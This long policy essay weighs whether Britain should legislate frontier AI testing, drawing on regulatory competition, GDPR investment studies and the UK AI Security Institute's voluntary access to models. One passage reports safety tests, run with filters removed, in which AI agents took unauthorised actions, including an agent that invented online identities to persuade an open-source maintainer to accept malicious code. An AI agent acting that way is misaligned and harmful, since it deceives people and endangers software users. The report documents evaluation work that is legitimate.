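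In the same example, ministers also hope to attract another 3 in investment. A company that has not yet built anything in Britain can easily change its plans, because it has no staff to move or building to sell. If four-fifths of the hoped-for investment went elsewhere, Britain would lose 2.4 in addition to the 0.1. Even if all the newcomers came and the rule covered them, the rule would be worth only 1.6 at home. A government with little investment to lose today can therefore still hold back from regulating because of the investment it hopes to gain. Those hopes may be exaggerated, but in this example they count for more than the developers already in the country.

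Small states may even benefit from competition. In models of tax competition that Wilson surveyed, a small region sets a lower tax than a large one and attracts more capital per worker, so its workers earn higher wages. If the difference in size is great enough, its residents are better off than they would be without competition. A middle power might likewise prefer to regulate less strictly than the United States rather than join an agreement with it. But it would then have to accept the risk from models built under its own weak rules.

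In another model, by Haufler and Wooton, two countries compete for a single foreign company and the larger one wins, because the company saves transport costs by locating near more customers. Market size should matter less for AI, since a developer can serve London from California at little extra cost. Britain's small market is therefore not much of a handicap in attracting laboratories, though it is a bigger one when Britain wants to set conditions for selling there.

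### What Delaware shows

The best-known example of states competing through their laws comes from American company law. A company can register in any state, regardless of where it has its headquarters, and the law of the state where it registers governs how its managers treat its shareholders. Delaware has attracted so many companies that critics accuse it of leading a race to the bottom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* makes the strongest version of this claim, that the competition can generate "only one result: deregulation". By this argument, voters and their representatives cannot impose meaningful rules on companies unless they first end the competition.

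Other scholars think this competition has produced better law, and some doubt that states compete much at all. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, considered the evidence on the direction of the race "almost necessarily inconclusive". He thought the two sides were closer than they appeared because moderates on both accept that companies sometimes choose laws that favour managers at shareholders' expense.

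Optimists about competition between states over company law rely on checks that would not work as well for AI safety. Shareholders must usually approve moving a company's registration to another state, and investors can pay less for shares in a company registered under bad law. People whom a dangerous model might harm have no vote on where its developer operates. The developer's share price would reflect their losses only if investors expected the company to pay for them.

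Lax rules are only part of the reason companies choose Delaware. Lawyers and investors know its law well, and its courts have built up many precedents, so companies value it partly because others use it. Kyle similarly argued that a frontier bill would end developers' uncertainty about future rules. A clear British law might attract some companies even if it cost them something to obey.

Moving a laboratory is also much harder than changing a company's registration, which usually takes a merger with a subsidiary in the new state. Spar and Yoffie, as summarised by Vogel and Kagan, found that multinationals are most likely to lead countries to weaken their rules when four conditions hold: their products or main inputs are the same everywhere, countries differ greatly, companies have sunk little money in their present sites, and moving costs little. Frontier developers can rent computing power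 in many countries, but they compete for particular researchers who may not want to leave London. Sunk costs and moving costs are both lower for a planned data centre.

### How competition can raise standards

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel argued that freer trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental rules. In his "California effect", foreign companies must meet the strict standards of a large, rich market to sell there. Once they have paid to change their products, they have a reason to want the same standards at home, because they would save money by making one version and their domestic rivals would have to catch up. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with this among developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards.

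Whether standards rise depends partly on what a rule covers. A buyer can check whether a car's exhaust is clean but can't tell from a piece of steel whether the furnace that made it polluted. Vogel and Kagan therefore concluded that standards for products were more likely to rise than standards for how companies make them. Standards were also more likely to rise when the stricter country had the larger market, when the change cost exporters little compared with what they earned there, and when a country's main export market had much stricter rules than its own.

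Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extended the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. She listed five conditions for a state to set rules for the world through its market alone. The state needs many customers, regulators able to enforce the rules, a political preference for strict rules, and a target that cannot move away. Companies must also find it impractical or uneconomic to make different versions for different places. The condition that the target cannot move away is her answer to the fear of losing investment. She said in an interview that capital can go elsewhere but consumers are not mobile (Bradford, 2021, *The European Union in a globalised world*).

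Britain meets some of these conditions, but its market is much smaller than the EU's, so its rules are less likely to change how developers behave worldwide, though they could still protect British customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes European, Chinese and Indian data rules as competing products, and predicts that developing economies will choose among them mainly by the cost of adoption. If that is right, other countries would be more likely to copy a British frontier AI law that is simple and cheap to adopt than an ambitious one.

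### Location rules and market rules

The difference between capital and consumers matters because Britain might base its law on where a company operates (a location rule) or on where its customers are (a market rule). The EU's AI Act contains a market rule. A passage from its recitals, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the act to companies outside the EU if they intend their systems' output to be used in the EU.

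Under a location rule, a developer can avoid the cost by moving its laboratory to France and continuing to sell to British customers. Under a market rule, it has to comply for as long as it sells in Britain, wherever its laboratory is. In the example of the two states, a state that regulates therefore loses no investment, so *d* is zero. A state that regulates alone gets 7 instead of 5, and one that matches its rival gets 9 instead of 7, so each should regulate whatever the other does. Whether Britain could enforce such a rule against a company in California is a separate, legal question.

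A developer can still escape a market rule by giving up its British customers. It will do so only if:

cost of complying with the British rule > profit from supplying Britain

Only the costs that Britain adds should count when judging whether a law would drive developers away. A company that already prepares safety tests for the EU would pay little more to send the results to the British government. Suppose a developer makes £200 million a year from British customers and a frontier law costs it £20 million. The developer would complain but stay. A smaller company making £5 million a year in Britain would leave if it faced the same cost, which is a reason to limit the law to the largest developers.

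Bradford reports that EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, but changed how Korean and Japanese manufacturers made theirs. Vogel and Kagan reported that when the EU banned hormone-treated beef, the United States did not tighten its hormone rules, although this cost its farmers an important market, because the change would have been expensive. Changing trapping methods was cheaper, and the EU's ban on fur from animals caught in leg traps did influence trapping in Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States. The fur ban also shows that a condition of sale can sometimes affect a company's methods as well as its product.

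A country of Britain's size has more power to require evidence, tests and incident reports than to change how a developer builds its models. A developer could give British testers access to a model without changing what it sells elsewhere. But if Britain required a different training method, the company might have to change the model for every customer in the world or train a second one. It would then weigh that cost against its British profit alone, and would be more likely to withdraw from Britain.

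Companies could also look for ways around a market rule without leaving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of a firm that puts a person between an AI system's decision and its use in the EU, and then disputes whether the output still comes from AI.

A market rule could apply to the developer or to the British businesses that build products on its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it, each deciding how much to invest in safety and performance under rules set by a regulator. Weak rules for the specialist alone can leave the product less safe than no rules would. In one worked case, regulating only the developer made the product slightly safer. The paper's model has a single regulator, so it cannot be used to test whether states would undercut one another. But it suggests that a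 British law could make products less safe if it avoided offending developers by putting all the duties on their customers.

Ministers might still fear that a market rule would drive away investment. A developer could threaten to cancel a British laboratory, even though cancelling it would not exempt the company from the law. Carrying out the threat would cost the company money if the laboratory was profitable, but making it could still help if ministers believed it and dropped the bill. The developer's home government might also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding models, and ministers would have to weigh that risk even if every company stayed.

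## Whether frontier AI rules have driven developers away

Competition between states should discourage regulation only if enough investment moves when one state tightens its rules, or if ministers think it will. Frontier developers now face some binding rules in the EU and California, and they can respond in several ways. If a developer withholds a model, customers lose a product but the laboratory stays. If it moves its researchers, the country loses salaries and expertise, though the developer's customers may not notice. If it cancels a data centre, the country usually loses a facility that has not yet been built.

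### Models delayed or withheld

Europeans often get new AI tools later than Americans. According to Euronews (2026), people usually blame the EU's Digital Markets Act, its AI Act or its data protection rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, tests this explanation on 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain.

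The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine others mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the biggest barrier, especially where developers had trained models on personal data, and it seemed to hold back image, audio and live video more than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, so Figueiredo (2026) headed her MLex report *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, referring to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

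Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, yet Britain had fewer delays. GovAI's researchers thought this was likely because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which a government can reduce without weakening its rules. This supports Kyle's 2024 argument that a clear frontier law would help developers, but it also means a vague one could cause delays.

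Britain never had to wait for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the leading model, although European software developers could build on it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

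By then American policy may have become the greater obstacle. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos offered to selected organisations. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, responded by proposing that the EU attract Anthropic's headquarters, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The Decoder thought this unrealistic, partly because Donald Trump might retaliate. But Pröll, whose country is already subject to the AI Act, listed legal certainty among the attractions Europe could offer.

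GovAI's data end only ten months after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, before the EU could enforce them. The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and their report did not go through formal peer review. Even so, it shows that regulation can delay a product, though not that any of the four companies moved a laboratory in response.

### The EU's code of practice

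The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The month before, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

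Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the act still applied to Meta. Its rules on the most capable models also apply to developers outside the EU, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) pointed out, so Meta could not have escaped them by closing its European offices.

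The signatures don't prove that developers like the rules. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing may have been the easiest way to comply for a company that wanted European customers.

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and two years later OpenAI signed the whole code. The final act differed from the draft he had criticised, so the threat may have helped OpenAI get better terms.

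xAI's choice matters for Britain because the chapter it accepted is the closest to what Labour's frontier bill was meant to cover, while one of those it declined deals with copyright, the subject that Kyle had just added to the bill.

### American state laws and the developers' lobbying

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. eTrade for all, a UN-led digital trade partnership, described it as the first enforceable American system aimed specifically at the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in the state. But California is unusually hard to leave, because so many of the industry's researchers, investors and competitors are there. Britain can't assume that developers would accept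 as much regulation to stay in London.

Some of these companies had fought a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI wrote to the sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so this prediction was never tested. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which requires much less.

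State legislators elsewhere have had similar results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state bills up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. Companies have little reason to leave over a law that requires what they already do, so their staying reveals little about how they would react to a stricter one. It is too early to judge New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, or Illinois's law on audits of frontier developers.

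Developers now often say they want regulation, as OpenAI has in Britain, but it is easy for a company to support rules in general when nobody knows yet what it will have to do. A company's lobbying on a particular bill is better evidence of which duties it would try to avoid. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that developers may object more to audits and shutdown powers than to publishing a safety plan.

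Lobbying is weak evidence that a company would leave, because writing to a legislator takes far less effort than moving a laboratory. A minister who treats every objection as a threat to leave will overestimate how much investment a law would drive away.

### Measured effects of data protection law

Economists have measured how older rules affected investment by comparing places that adopted them with places that did not. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment deals in young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the change in the law. It uses two databases of deals from January 2014 to April 2019.

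The three economists then worked with Mario Leccese to find out which investors had pulled back. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, followed deals to the end of 2019 and compared EU countries with American states month by month, adjusting for unemployment, interest rates and income. They counted Britain as part of the EU because the GDPR still applied there in those years. The 2021 study's figures below come from *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

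| Monthly deals in EU companies after the GDPR | Fall relative to American companies |
|---|---|
| All deals (2021 study) | 26.1% |
| Companies that rely more on data (2021 study) | about 31% |
| Early-stage deals (2021 study) | 34% |
| Deals led by American investors (2025 study) | 20.6% |
| Deals by EU investors (2025 study) | 13.0%, not statistically significant |

Some American investors kept investing in Europe. The probability that American and European investors would share a deal rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. The economists argue that the GDPR made it harder to judge from a distance whether a young company was complying, so Americans relied on local partners.

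These results complicate the distinction between location rules and market rules. The GDPR is a market rule, so in theory it gives nobody a reason to invest elsewhere, yet investment in European companies fell. A likely reason is that young companies sell at home first. An American start-up can put off entering Europe until it can pay for lawyers, while a French one has to comply from its first customer.

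A frontier developer in London differs from a start-up because it already sells around the world. The GDPR's effect on start-ups is therefore a strong argument for exempting small companies, as Labour's frontier bill would have done, but a weaker one against regulating large companies.

The percentages probably also overstate how much investment Europe lost. The economists measured the gap between Europe and the United States, which grows when American investment rises even if European investment stays level. In their charts, American investors' deals at home increased after the GDPR took effect. The negative effects were largest in the first six months of enforcement, and the data end in 2019, too soon to show whether investment recovered. Of the four economists, only Jia and Wagman acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

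### Environmental rules and the location of factories

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 worked more like a location rule. Regulators were stricter with factories where the air was dirtier than a national standard allowed, so a company could avoid the strictest requirements by building somewhere cleaner. Greenstone estimated in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. He called these losses modest compared with American manufacturing as a whole.

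Legal Planet's *Jobs and Environmental Regulation* (2022), which summarises a later review of the research, put the loss at about 40,000 jobs a year out of 17 million. That is close to the yearly average of Greenstone's total over 15 years. The same review found that another part of the law, which let companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, had no detectable effect on jobs. How a rule is designed may therefore matter as much as whether there is one.

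Many of the jobs lost in counties with strict environmental rules went to other counties. In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025) used confidential census records to follow factories for 20 years. Employment at strictly regulated factories fell by 26% relative to less regulated ones. The researchers used an economic model to attribute 45% of that gap to growth in the less regulated places. The strictly regulated places therefore lost about 14% of their employment, far below the 40% at which regulating alone stopped being worthwhile in the illustrative two-state example.

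Across the whole country, production in the polluting industries fell by only 1.3%.

Companies with several factories did much of the shifting, by expanding those outside the strictly regulated areas. Frontier developers also work in several places, so they could respond to a British location rule by hiring in Paris or San Francisco instead of closing the London office. Such a change would be slow and hard to see. Curtis and colleagues suggested that their estimate may be an upper limit on movement between countries, since production usually moves more easily within a country. That may be less true of AI computing, because a company can rent chips abroad more easily than it can move a steelworks.

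Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, repeated part of the analysis using the government's official list of strictly regulated areas. For the years before 1978, earlier researchers had inferred the list from pollution readings. The new estimate of lost jobs, about 500,000, was close to Greenstone's, but all the losses came after 1978, when regulators began to require large new factories in these areas to match the lowest emissions achieved anywhere and to pay for cuts at existing factories. Between 1972 and 1976, being on the official list had no significant effect on jobs or on the main pollutant the researchers studied.

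In 1978, regulators also changed the size of the areas they regulated, so the stricter requirements may not explain the whole difference. Still, the early version of the law neither moved many jobs nor cleaned the air, and the later version did both. SB 53 may resemble the early version. If Britain wants a frontier law that changes what developers do, it should expect to lose some investment, though the evidence from factories suggests the loss would be limited.

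### The Stargate UK pause

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 of Nvidia's chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The only site the companies named was Cobalt Park, in the government's North East growth zone. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing the project and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

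OpenAI's regulatory concern was mainly copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. In late March ministers had adopted a temporary position that denied developers open access to copyrighted work for training. Britain had no frontier law and no published bill, so a frontier law cannot have caused the pause unless OpenAI feared a future one, which its statement did not mention. Copyright is not a convincing explanation either, because Nscale had described the project as a way to deploy OpenAI's technology in Britain, and a rule on training data matters much less to a data centre that runs finished models.

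OpenAI also had financial reasons to stop. Bloomberg reported that it was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported that the company had no plans to expand its main Stargate data centre in Texas and had recently closed its AI video app. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's stated concerns were real but unlikely to be its only reasons. He thought the company might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. Lord Clement-Jones called its complaint about regulation "laughable", since copyright raised similar problems elsewhere in Europe.

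The Stargate UK plan may never have been firm. Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* reported little progress on Stargate itself, and the £31 billion in its headline referred to wider technology investment across Britain. In July, Дорошенко reported in *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*, for the Ukrainian technology outlet Gagadget, that OpenAI had never visited the site and that $26 billion of the announced investment was only an estimate of what the equipment would be worth. If he was right, Britain lost little actual investment.

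OpenAI kept its researchers in Britain when it paused the data centre. It said that London was home to its largest international research hub and that it was still investing in people there, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. The same British laws applied to the hub and the data centre, so the different decisions must have had other causes, such as the data centre's need for cheap electricity.

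Politicians drew different lessons from OpenAI's decision to pause its UK Stargate project. Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, blamed energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). Lord Holmes, also a Conservative, told Computer Weekly that the pause showed the need for a British AI bill, because companies wanted clarity. The two positions are compatible if investors are deterred by uncertainty about future rules.

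### Electricity, researchers and capital

Six months later Nscale lost another customer when Microsoft withdrew from its planned AI supercomputer in Essex, which would have been the largest of its kind in Britain. Microsoft had learned that the site might not get enough power from the grid until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) gives the same reason. Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

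Britain's problem with data centres therefore seems to be electricity more than regulation. TechRadar described British energy costs as the highest in Europe, and City AM also mentioned delays in connecting to the grid and a complicated planning system. Keeping frontier AI law weak would fix none of these problems, so a minister who wanted more computing power in Britain would achieve more by getting a site connected to the grid five years earlier.

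Laboratories need much less electricity than data centres. A frontier law would not by itself drive out researchers who already live in London, but it could affect how many more a company hires, particularly if it restricted experiments in Britain that the company could run elsewhere.

For start-ups, the shortage of capital is a much larger problem than any single law. Jia and colleagues reported that annual venture investment in the EU averaged 0.2% of GDP over the past decade, against 0.7% in the United States. Even if the GDPR had cut that investment by 26%, reversing the whole effect would raise the EU's figure only to about 0.27%. The United States also has 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU, which helps explain why promising European companies look for American investors.

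### What nobody can measure yet

The EU has been able to enforce its duties on general-purpose models only since August 2026, which is too recent to judge their effect. Companies often plan laboratories and data centres years ahead, so a decision made because of those duties might not become public until 2027 or later. Such a decision would also be hard to identify, because a company that decides not to open an office in London usually has no reason to announce it, and one that cancels a project can choose the most convenient explanation.

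There are also too few frontier developers to study with the methods that economists used on factories and start-ups. Curtis and colleagues compared thousands of factories, but one decision by OpenAI or Google could change the result for a whole country. Researchers would struggle to find a similar company that the rules did not affect, since the largest developers all sell in both the EU and California.

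City AM reported in 2025 that ministers feared discouraging American investment. This was a reasonable guess, but they did not yet have evidence for it from any frontier law. They could have learned something by asking developers what a British duty would add to the work they already do for the EU and California, and which projects would no longer be worthwhile as a result. The consultation that Kyle promised in July 2024 would have been the obvious time to ask.

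## What voluntary testing access gives Britain

Ministers never held that consultation, and they now argue that voluntary agreements already give Britain much of what a testing law would. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had pre-release access to models by law. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States whose government tested the unreleased models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought the companies cooperated because the British state had become good at testing, so anyone proposing a change had to show that a law would work better. Eleven weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked two of those three companies to hold new models back from British testers.

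### From agreement to release

The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model. Britain's memorandums with the three companies are not binding, so each company can decide model by model. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused, since refusal broke an agreement made at the Bletchley Park summit.

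Ministers have preferred to keep such details private. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models it had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament. In July he told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but he did not mention xAI or Meta. Unless a developer or AISI discloses it, outsiders have no reliable way to learn that a model went untested.

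The developer also controls the timetable. AISI tests some models before release and others afterwards. Narayan told the July hearing that AISI got its first look "well before deployment", but Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised two cases. AISI had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short, and it had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate these models and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set" of tests. Both could be right, because AISI might run many tests on a model and still not check the version that customers receive.

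The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. For these tests, the developers' cooperation can give AISI much more access than an ordinary customer gets. In one set of tests in July 2026, AISI turned off the companies' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, to find out what the models could do without them. A subscriber running the same tests would have been testing the filters as much as the models.

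AISI aims to publish its results "where possible", and developers include some of them in the safety documents that accompany a release. According to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint, AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and talk in private of their concerns about new systems. MPs have also had trouble getting answers. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away, and eventually gave evidence on 13 October. Parliament has therefore learned most of what it knows about how well voluntary access works from the people who run it.

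If AISI finds a serious problem, it tells the developer and suggests remedies. It also shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use it to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services. This may be the most dependable benefit of access, because Britain can strengthen its own defences even if the developer ignores the advice.

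The developer then decides whether to release the model. When Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop a release, Narayan agreed. "We cannot stop those models", he said, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He concluded that the country should focus on withstanding the risks, since it could not contain them. That argument is strong for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for a closed model such as Claude, because its developer can switch off the systems through which customers reach it. Anthropic did so in June 2026 on another government's orders.

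### What the tests have found

By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years and found a clear upward trend in their abilities over the previous 18 months, according to Narayan's written answer on Parallel Parliament.

Ministers say developers act on the findings. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan wrote in March 2026 that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities that companies "such as OpenAI and Anthropic" had dealt with before release. This is the government's best evidence that developers have changed their products because of AISI. It would be more persuasive if ministers named a flaw, described the fix and published tests from before and after. It is also easy for a company to decide to fix a security hole that a government laboratory finds for free. A much harder test of the arrangement would be whether a company follows advice that would delay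 a launch by three months, and ministers have not pointed to such a case.

The July tests are a better documented result. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI ran 122 tests over four days on agents powered by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the tests, about 8%. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, a reader cannot tell how much worse Mythos 5 behaved.

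In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs. AISI had removed the filters and given the agents internet access, so the 8% figure does not describe what ordinary customers would see. AISI did make public what the models would sometimes do when given the opportunity. The experiment also shows that a government tester can create some of the danger it is studying, since the agents reached real people.

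These findings could improve Mythos 5's safeguards or inform work on its successor, but they came too late to affect Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5 in June. AISI had also tested the model beforehand. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told peers on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks.

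By then the American Commerce Department had already intervened. On 12 June it told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office gives the reason as an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to involve a narrow "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department and the company negotiated privately for 18 days before Anthropic restored some access.

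British officials knew a good deal about these models but could only give advice, while American officials took them off the market with a letter. The American intervention was not very careful. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, confirmed that other government agencies had not reviewed it. But it shows that a government with legal power over a developer can withdraw a closed model very quickly.

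### The interruption of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access first. The Financial Times reported that American testers had received it, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release.

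De Zoete explained the omission in a letter to Byrne, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", which would mean it had not singled out AISI. De Zoete also stressed that AISI spoke to its industry partners every day and still tested "some of" the world's most capable models before release. In July, Narayan had claimed that it tested all the core models from three companies.

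Anthropic's announcement suggested that the restriction on Mythos 5.1 was not entirely its choice. The company said it was working with the American government to open the model to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

Politico published its story on 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A person familiar with the matter and a senior American official said the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report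 to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, although the government played down its importance.

News reports of the request imply different outcomes for Britain. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report, described the companies as holding models back "until a US review". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also described American testers going first. Both accounts support the view that Washington delayed access. ITPro went further, writing in its opening line that AISI "won't be granted access" to new models. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in October that the Trump administration had "blocked" all testing bodies outside the United States.

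The evidence better supports describing the September request as a delay than as a block. All these accounts of it go back to Politico, whose sources described a temporary review, which ITPro also mentioned later in its article. "Blocked" is a fair word for June, when the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, and for Mythos 5.1, which nobody outside the United States had received.

A delay can still defeat the purpose of early testing. If the American review ends on launch day, AISI receives the model when everyone else does. It is unclear whether this happened with the three models launched on 22 September, or how consistently Washington applied its rule. The senior official called it American policy for "every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release less than a month earlier. Perhaps the Americans had finished reviewing Astra by then, or perhaps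 the policy was newer than the official implied.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a resumption, but the model he named was Google's, and Politico's story had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement is good evidence that AISI was getting new American models again, but weaker evidence that those two companies had gone back to sharing everything or that Washington had dropped its demand to go first.

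### What a legal duty would have changed

Labour's original frontier bill would have made developers submit their models to AISI. This would have helped most in cases like those of 2024, when some companies did not provide access. The bill could also have set a minimum testing period and required developers to submit the final version, which would have dealt with Maynard's complaints. eWeek pointed out that the government would have to decide whether to test only the underlying model or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and internet access. The July results suggest that testing the agent matters a great deal.

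A British legal duty to provide testing access would not have removed the licence requirement in the June order. A company that needed an American licence to show its model to foreigners could have obeyed both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain until it got the licence.

The duty would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1 either. A market rule would have applied once Anthropic supplied British customers, and it was not supplying any. A location rule might have applied if Anthropic had developed the model partly in London, but it would have given the company a reason to do that work elsewhere.

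The September request is the case in which a law might have made the most difference. As far as the reports show, the request had no legal order behind it, and companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and annoying the White House. The choice was easy because AISI could not penalise them. Under a statutory duty, a company that launched in Britain without a British test would have been breaking the law. To comply, it could have turned down the White House, or waited for the American review, given the model to AISI and launched in Britain a few weeks late. British customers would have got the model later, but a British official would have examined it first. This assumes that Britain could enforce the duty against a company in California, which is a separate question.

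Even if developers had been required to submit their models, they could still have released them, so the Commons committee also wanted a regulator that could ban a launch.

The American government also relies on voluntary agreements. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported that in May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reviewing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under such agreements. The center's budget is much smaller than AISI's, but Washington also has authority over the companies' exports and a president whom their executives do not want to offend. AISI's greater skill did not protect its access once the companies faced these pressures.

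### Goodwill as a reason not to legislate

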